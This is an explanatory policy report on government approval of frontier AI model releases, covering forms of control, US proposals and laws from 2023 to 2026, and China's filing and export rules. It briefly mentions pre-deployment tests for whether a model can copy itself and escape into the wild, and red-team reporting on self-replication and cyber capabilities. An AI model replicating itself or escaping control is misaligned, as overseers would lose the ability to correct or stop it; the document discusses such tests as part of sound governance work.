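# Government approval of AI model releases: whether it is tightening and what a mandatory requirement would involve

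## Ways to control the release of an AI model

Under a system of government approval, a developer may not release a new artificial intelligence model until a public authority approves it. Such approval is also called licensing, preclearance or a permit. The debate is about frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank paper in favour of compulsory review, compares these models to medicines and nuclear technology, which the United States vets before they reach the public.

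No federal law requires government approval of AI model releases, but the US government has intervened in them. In June 2026, it placed export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit a new model family to vetted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month and reserved the right to reconsider. On 2 June, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which provides for a voluntary review and disclaims any licensing requirement. Whether these events amount to a move toward mandatory approval depends on how one defines "release" and "approval", both of which are broad terms.

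### What counts as release

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are enough to run a copy of it. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company either use it or have a copy of the file. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

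A developer may begin with a limited preview for chosen partners and then open the model to anyone over the internet. It may also sell access through cloud firms, which run the model in their own data centres for their own customers. The cloud firm then also controls access, but the customers still never receive the weights. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this kind of arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as allowing the developer to enforce rules of use, monitor what happens and revoke access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of deployers because the developer can then easily update or shut down every running instance if a problem turns up.

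A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, because nobody can collect the copies that others have downloaded. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) notes that people use "open source" both for models with downloadable weights and for fully open ones, which also come with source code and training data. The difference matters little for control, since the weights alone let a user run the model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of a regulatory proposal by OpenAI, points out that the developer of an open-weight model also cannot observe incidents, so a duty to report them would achieve little. Withdrawing a hosted model ends access but does not undo what users have already done or learned with it.

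Any law on release has to define which of these events it covers. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill from five senators led by Mitt Romney that Congress did not pass, used a broad definition. To "deploy" a model meant to release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. This would have covered a limited preview but not internal deployment, which is a company's in-house use of its own model. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses.

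### Five forms of control

Suppose a company called Alder has finished a model, Heron, and plans to offer paying customers online access to it from 1 March. Alder's own tests show that Heron finds security flaws in hospital software faster than any human team. What happens next depends on which law applies to Alder.

The lightest form of control is a duty to publish safety information. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) studies how to implement such rules, starting from the first year of California's law, SB 53. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites European requirements that a company's model report also justify the decision to release. Under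 a publication duty, Alder posts its documents and releases Heron on 1 March. Alder makes the decision itself, and because no official has a role before release, official silence has no effect. Alder may also have wide latitude over what to leave out of the documents. To address this problem in the similar duty that OpenAI proposes, Khan suggests making developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

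A duty to notify gives an authority advance warning of a release. Alder must tell an agency on 1 February that Heron is coming and what it can do. This gives officials time to prepare, or to persuade Alder to change its plans, but Alder still decides and can release Heron on schedule even if the agency never replies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the duty could expand in stages, with developers first announcing planned training runs, later submitting a risk assessment for each, and eventually perhaps waiting for a regulator's approval.

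Test access means giving officials the model itself to test. It can be voluntary, as under Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before other trusted partners receive them. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the federal standards institute, NIST, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make testing compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release.

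Under OpenAI's terms, the testers receive Heron in February, confirm that it can break into hospital networks, and recommend that Alder restrict it. Alder must disclose the findings and its response, but may still release Heron on 1 March. If the testers miss their deadline, Alder may release it without penalty. Khan objects that such a rule constrains developers least when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension as a better default. The objection is somewhat persuasive, given that Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic assessment.

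Under a halt power, a developer can release a model without approval, and the model stays available unless officials order the developer to stop or withdraw it. Alder releases Heron on 1 March. On 9 March, after an attack on a hospital, the agency orders Heron offline, and Alder has to comply. The power works only while the developer controls access to the model. If Alder had published the weights on 1 March, the order would have removed Heron from Alder's own servers but would not have affected copies that others had downloaded.

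Under an approval requirement, Alder must apply to the agency and cannot release Heron until the agency consents. If officials have not answered by 1 March, or even by 1 June, Alder must keep waiting. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) makes the same distinction for permits in general, between activities "permitted until prohibited" and those "prohibited until permitted". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers requiring approval at three points: before training, before publication of the weights and before access through an API. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the bills before Congress in December 2026, would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

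These forms of control can overlap. Biber and Ruhl describe "notice-of-intent" systems, which combine notification with a power to halt: a company announces what it will do and may proceed unless the agency stops it. An approval law that treats every application as granted once a deadline passes would work in much the same way. An agency that approves everything within a week may also trouble developers less than one that often halts models. Still, grouping the forms together can mislead, because it matters whether a developer may release a model before the agency acts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national capacities, counts "approval, licensing or filing requirements" as a single indicator, although a filing requirement would let Alder release Heron on 1 March without waiting for approval.

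Developers may also wait for government consent that no law requires them to seek, which is known as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* applies the term to the federal framework that officials reportedly finalised in August 2026, calling it voluntary "in name only". A review under Executive Order 14409 is not a permit by Biber and Ruhl's definition, because a permit lifts a statutory prohibition and no statute prohibits the release of a frontier model. A company may still wait for consent if it fears an export control or some other reprisal.

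### Six questions for judging whether control has tightened

Because the labels slip, it is safer to compare arrangements by their working parts.

1. Is there a legal duty? A developer that can decline without breaking the law is under no approval requirement, even if no developer ever declines. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage under the executive order if major companies stay out.

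2. What is the default if the authority is silent? If silence means release, the authority has to find the time, the evidence and the will to act. If silence means no release, the developer carries the cost of every delay.

3. Which models and which events are covered? Romney's bill applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a figure that a developer can work out in advance. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified threshold of cyber capability. The event matters as much as the model, since a rule about public release leaves previews and internal use alone, and a rule written for new models may or may not catch an updated version of an old one.

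4. Who sets the standard, and is it public? Officials have not published the 2026 framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists the models it covers among the things outsiders do not know, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set in statute. Publication does not settle who wrote the standard, though. Khan argues that a neutral law resting on industry-authored benchmarks is in effect an industry regime.

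5. How long can review last? A limit is worth little unless something follows when it expires. The executive order caps the government's head start at 30 days, but Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* observes that the clock runs to release to "trusted partners", a term the order leaves undefined. No limit applies to the stage after that, when only those partners have the model.

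6. Can a refusal be challenged? For Biber and Ruhl, review by a court is part of what makes something a permit. Mark and Scher add that a licensing scheme which touches on speech needs clear standards and prompt decisions, with the burden on the government to justify a denial. A company that has held a model back at an official's request may have no refusal to take to court.

The answers to these questions can vary independently. A secret standard with no appeal can burden a company more than a statute with a published test and a 30-day limit, even though only the statute imposes a legal duty. The answers on legal duty and silence determine whether an approval requirement exists, and the other four affect how burdensome and fair it is.

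### Statute, agency rule and executive order

In the United States, whether a company has a legal duty depends largely on the kind of instrument the government uses. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. It can forbid private companies to do something, set penalties and let an agency make exceptions.

An agency rule fills in the details under a power granted by statute. It binds companies too, but the agency must ordinarily publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, and courts can strike the rule down. This procedure slows an agency trying to keep pace with new models. Khan defends the procedure, arguing that open consultation guards against capture by the industry and lets companies plan.

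An executive order lets the president tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but it cannot by itself make releasing a model unlawful. Just Security's essay concludes that Trump could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without invoking an existing statute, which Executive Order 14409 does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. Under the order's terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The disclaimer about licensing limits what officials can do on the basis of the order. Agencies keep every power they already hold by law, so the order does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against a particular model.

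Orders are also easy to undo, because a president can rescind one without Congress, while repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. President Joe Biden signed an earlier order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

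## 2023 to early 2026: licensing proposed and set aside in the United States

Licensing became a prominent idea in US AI policy in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next three years, Congress passed no licensing law, President Trump cancelled a federal requirement to report on the largest training runs, and the White House advised Congress against creating an AI regulator. California and New York passed laws that require disclosure rather than licensing.

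### What the 2023 proposals would have licensed

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for powerful models. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman described a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away (*Transcript*, Hendrix, 2023, published by Tech Policy Press). A model would have to pass set tests before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape into the wild, and independent auditors would check the results.

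Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models would need a license. Altman answered that the easiest measure was the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold that could move as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and gave as examples a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents. He did not think the models available at the time needed such a scheme, which was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence.

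Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was softer. It called for "licensing or registration requirements", and registration alone would not require government approval.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to medicines. A developer would have to argue that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would judge the argument before the model reached a mass audience. Marcus also wanted an agency that could recall a model after its release.

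The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, announced a short legislative framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model and already on the market, so the senators' threshold was well below Altman's.

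Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that maintained programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework set no safety standard for the models themselves, no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal, and it left unclear whether each new model would need its own approval. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government could not license developers properly until it had defined the key elements of what it was licensing.

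*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea in more detail. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. They listed licensing as one of several options, after voluntary certification and a supervisory authority with power to fine. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 could impose a burden out of proportion to their risks.

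Their deployment licence would apply to the wide release of a new frontier model. To get and keep it, the developer would have to show compliance with safety standards, much as a drug company must properly test a drug before selling it. The proposed standards included assessing whether the model has dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is, letting outside experts examine it, and matching the terms of release to the risk, which could mean unrestricted release, release with safeguards or no release. New findings after release would trigger another assessment.

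The paper also considered a licence to develop models. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company may use one internally or try it out on a small scale long before then. Some models may never go on general sale. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Such permits are rarer, but experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and US laboratories must register to hold certain dangerous pathogens.

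Anderljung and colleagues suggested, among other options, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training to decide which models need a licence. A company that can afford that much computing can probably also afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing yields a more capable model each year. If efficiency doubled annually, a model trained with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could, after two years, match one that had needed 10<sup>26</sup>, yet it would not need a licence. To address this, they proposed lowering the threshold over time by a formula tied to test results.

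### Objections and replies

BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported the next day that some AI experts disdained Altman's suggestion and others applauded it. People at the hearing, including some who favoured a licence, had already raised many of the objections.

One objection was that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others at the front, and that start-ups and independent researchers should have a lighter regime. Marcus agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests and the rules change little in practice but cost enough to keep small firms out. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them.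 They proposed subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before officials could go to work for companies they had regulated. A threshold spares firms that stay below the frontier, but a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI would still need a licence for its first competitive model.

Open-weight models were harder to regulate. Altman wanted to leave the open-source community alone below the threshold, but anyone could download a model just under it and train it further until it crossed. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less computing than the threshold. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, these rules would start at 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, which gives some support to the fear that licensing would spread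 to open models well short of the frontier. For some supporters, restricting open models was part of the purpose. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, wanted the government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

Licensing also needs a test that an applicant can pass or fail, and in 2023 nobody had agreed on one. Altman offered to send senators a list of dangerous capabilities to test for. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that no rigorous method could establish in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, and that premature rules might lock in poor standards. They proposed investing in tests first and updating the rules often. They also argued against waiting for certainty, because building an effective regulator takes a long time and AI advances quickly. This is a reasonable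 case for starting work on standards, but it leaves open how an agency should decide applications in the meantime. A disclosure law avoids the problem, since a company can publish its test results before anyone has agreed on a pass mark.

IBM's Christina Montgomery, the third witness, opposed a new agency and wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Existing regulators could then act at once in their own fields. Hirono doubted that this would work for a general-purpose tool, because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Senator Chris Coons added that existing agencies lacked money and legal powers. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a licence.

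Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". A weak agency is a problem for any kind of regulation, but if releases require approval, it also delays every one of them.

Other critics worried about American competitiveness. Thierer (2024), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*, told a House committee that Europe had chosen heavy-handed mandates and fallen behind, while 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American. The figure is weak evidence about AI licensing, because those companies grew large before Europe had an AI law. But the worry was widely shared. In 2023, Altman had said the first danger of a new agency was that the United States might slow its own industry and let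 China or another country get ahead. Anderljung and colleagues tentatively believed that rules aimed at a small group of models could support useful innovation, partly because smaller companies could then build on those models with more confidence.

The same paper also warned that a government able to block a model might use that power for narrow political ends, a danger that received less attention at the time. The paper offered no ready answer beyond careful thought about who should hold the authority and what checks to put on it.

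Licensing did have support. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) backed licences for models like GPT-4 and quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the framework "a strong and positive step". Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported pre-approval of certain AI systems by a regulator like the FDA. A later survey put support at 70 percent. But Anderljung and colleagues, like Altman, had tied licensing to dangers that the models of 2023 did not yet pose. This probably weakened the case for acting quickly, since legislators would have had to accept the burdens of licensing before seeing the harm it was meant to prevent.

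### Executive Order 14110: reports without approval

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 adopted the computing threshold but did not require a licence. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial capacity for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). This requirement covered "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models with possible security risks. Until the department set its own criteria, the threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

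Companies had to report three kinds of information about these models:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against theft and sabotage
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

Until federal guidance on testing was ready, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

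The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second within a single data centre. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials could therefore learn who had the means to train a large model, as well as who was training one.

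These reporting rules did not let the department decide whether a model could be released. A company like Alder in the earlier example, whose tests showed that its model could break into hospital networks, would have had to send in the results but could still have released the model on schedule. The order only started a public consultation on open weights, noting "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". It did leave room for stricter rules, asking the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating the training, release and use of models that might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

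In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the department would have followed up with questions. In January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's order and a number of others through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service.

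### California and New York choose disclosure

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was stricter than anything in Biden's order. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

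SB 1047 would have let developers judge a model's risk themselves and release it without a licence or any other approval. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer misjudged the risk. For companies, this might have been less predictable than licensing, because they would have had no official decision to rely on if harm followed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, an objection similar to Montgomery's argument to the Senate. A later expert report, commissioned by Newsom, strongly emphasised transparency. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, that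 report may have encouraged Wiener to turn a new bill, SB 53, into a transparency law.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the largest developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

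A developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a statement that breaches the law, or does not follow its own framework, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Penalizing developers for not following their frameworks gives their published promises some legal force. But no official has to approve a framework's content, so a company can comply by following an undemanding one. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, which may help keep the computing threshold from becoming outdated.

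The industry was divided over SB 53. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters and two technology associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, among the opponents. Other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

Like SB 1047, the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The act went further than California's by creating an office for AI transparency within New York's Department of Financial Services.

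| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, with agreed amendments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework and reports; notice of critical incidents within 15 days | Published framework; notice of safety incidents within 72 hours |
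| Highest penalty | A share of the model's training costs | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to start on 1 January 2027 |

### The White House framework and later changes of position

By 2025 the mood in Washington had changed, and so had Altman's message. That May he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 testimony, in which he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit models. Hawley and Blumenthal still wanted federal oversight, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before putting an advanced model on the market (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval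 framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

The Trump administration meanwhile turned to the state laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told two of his advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, and the administration released them on 20 March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommended that existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors and that industry lead on standards. Montgomery had argued for much the same arrangement in 2023.

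The framework also asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, but they could not regulate AI development, which the White House considered inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalise developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were obvious candidates for an override because both apply to developers of frontier models. PJ Media's *Trump's National Policy Framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasted the framework with New York's new office. The recommendations had no legal force and left both state laws unchanged.

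The framework covered frontier models only briefly. It recommended that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and that they plan for any security concerns in consultation with developers. It proposed no duty to submit a model for testing and no power to stop a release. It also recommended that Congress bar the government from coercing AI companies to alter content for partisan reasons, which relates to Anderljung and colleagues' concern about abuse of power.

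Several of these positions shifted again within months. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory testing, which was stricter than Altman's 2025 position but less strict than the licence proposed in 2023. That same month, the administration adopted the voluntary review and the export controls, moving further from its March position of leaving release decisions to developers. Neither measure required the new regulator that the White House had advised against.

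## 2023 to 2026: release rules in other countries

While the United States debated licensing, other governments made their own rules. China requires companies to pass an official review before offering most chatbots to the public. The European Union lets developers release models without permission, but since August 2026 it has been able to order models off the market. India demanded government permission in March 2024 and dropped the demand two weeks later. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing, and South Korea imposes safety duties but lets companies decide whether to release their models.

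### How a company files a chatbot in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued jointly by seven agencies and in effect since 15 August 2023. An earlier draft required a security assessment of every generative AI service. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the final text requires one only for services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague and in practice covers most chatbots open to the public.

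A company that wants to launch such a service goes through five steps:

1. It assesses the service against a national technical standard, or hires a testing firm to do so. The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards around it.
2. It files its algorithm in an online government register, stating what the algorithm does and attaching a self-assessment.
3. It applies to the cyberspace office of its province. The application includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions.
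4. The provincial office checks the papers and tries out the model. It can send the application back for changes.
5. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), reviews the application again with other ministries. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number, which the company must display.

The algorithm register is older than the chatbot rules. *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces it to March 2022 rules on recommendation feeds, which regulators extended in January 2023 to software that generates text, voices and images. The 2022 rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch and give officials 30 working days to respond. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the wider review.

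The test questions are mostly about content. The technical document TC260-003 set the numerical requirements in February 2024, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a further sample of harmless questions on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything sensitive.

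The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. None of them specifically concerns a model's ability to hack computers or help build weapons. Alder, the company in the earlier example, could in principle pass with a model that can break into hospital networks, if the model answered political questions acceptably. China has the strictest release rule of the five jurisdictions, but the tests it requires mainly cover risks other than those that prompted the American proposals.

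### How many services pass, and which ones need to

The number of filings has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives a total of 302 services at the end of 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026) gives 1,245 by 31 October 2026. That is 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

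These figures show that the CAC can handle a large volume, but they give little indication of how strict it is. The announcements list only services that completed the process, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or count the companies that gave up. Most of the services are also far from the frontier.

In February 2026, Beijing's city government gave a rare figure for how long filing takes. It had cut the average to two months by assigning officials to guide companies individually, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies in the city had filed 216 models by then. Two months is twice the maximum period of government access under the American executive order. Filing may take longer elsewhere in China, since Beijing has the most filings and probably the most experienced officials.

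A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model has an easier route than national review. It registers with its local cyberspace office instead. By the end of October 2026, 955 apps and functions had been registered this way. In *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?*, Zhu and Lü (2026) warn that businesses often give too little thought to whether they can go live as soon as they have connected a model. They usually can't if the app is open to the public.

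The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI, including for research or internal use, without offering it to the public in China. A tool for a company's own staff normally needs no filing. A supplier that sells access only to other businesses may still need to file its model, because its customers can use the simpler registration only if that model is already on the national list.

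The measures regulate services, so they mostly do not cover published weights. Uploading a model for others to download does not by itself count as offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, but a company that downloads the weights and uses them to run a public service must file or register. The measures therefore control what ordinary users in China see but do little to limit who holds copies of Chinese models worldwide.

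Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that the CAC may take down unfiled public services, especially those with many users or illegal content, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. Merits & Tree's *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (2026) reports that the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI. That total covers all kinds of violation, not only missing filings.

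Whether this counts as licensing depends partly on legal form. Chinese law does not let a ministry create a licence by its own rules, and the Interim Measures call the procedure a filing. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that this label is out of date because registration began as a light requirement after launch, but regulators then began withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. The steps above support this argument. A company that has heard nothing cannot safely launch, so the filing is in practice an approval requirement.

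Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also argues from the Chinese case that a US review limited to cyber weapons might grow into control over models' output. The Chinese case shows that a filing requirement can become a veto. It is weaker evidence that this would happen elsewhere, because the Chinese state controlled publishing and the internet long before it regulated chatbots, and a company there has little chance of stopping a regulator in court.

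### What China changed in 2026

In July 2026, separate rules took effect for companion chatbots and other services that imitate human relationships. Providers must carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial cyberspace office before launch. They must do both again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Few release rules require a second check because a product has gained users.

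Filing has also spread to models that run directly on phones. Seven of the 124 services that completed filing in July and August were of this kind, according to Yicai's *124 Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026). These models can work without contacting the company's servers, so the company has less control over them after release than over a hosted chatbot.

On 3 July the CAC proposed a broader change, a draft revision of its basic regulation on internet information services, which dates from 2000. The draft has 94 articles and a new section on AI services, according to Yicai's *Cyberspace Administration Again Seeks Comments on Internet Services Rules* (2026). It would require anyone running an internet information service in China to get approval from the telecommunications authority. In CCTV News' *New Draft Rules Cover Online AI and the Protection of Minors*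 (2026), the law professor Wang Limei said that uniform approval would keep out services that lack basic security systems. The approval would cover a company's online service, not a particular model. But because the draft is an administrative regulation, which can create a real licence under Chinese law, it would give official consent a firmer legal basis than the Interim Measures do.

The other large change concerns exports. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. *The Commerce Ministry Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Unlike the chatbot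 tests, the proposal would regulate dangerous capabilities.

For restricted models, the treatment would depend on how a foreign customer gets access:

- Access through an API, an app or a website would need no export licence, and neither would a small version running on the customer's own device.
- Open-source release would receive an automatic licence, more or less as soon as the company applied.
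- Installing the model on computers abroad would need a licence, though the company could get an automatic one for lower-risk cases such as its own overseas cloud.

Technology that is already public would stay outside the controls. The proposal is therefore lenient towards open weights, but developers would have to go through an export official to publish the weights of any model that contains restricted technology. An automatic licence places little burden on a developer today, but the ministry could later make it less automatic.

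Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register with the commerce ministry before transferring or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad. A week later, AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported that two leading developers had won state approval. Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Open-Source Release and Overseas Licensing* (2026), in Chinese, reported only that the firms had completed registration and then gone ahead. The ministry's announcement requires only registration and does not mention a decision by officials, so "approval" probably overstates what happened.

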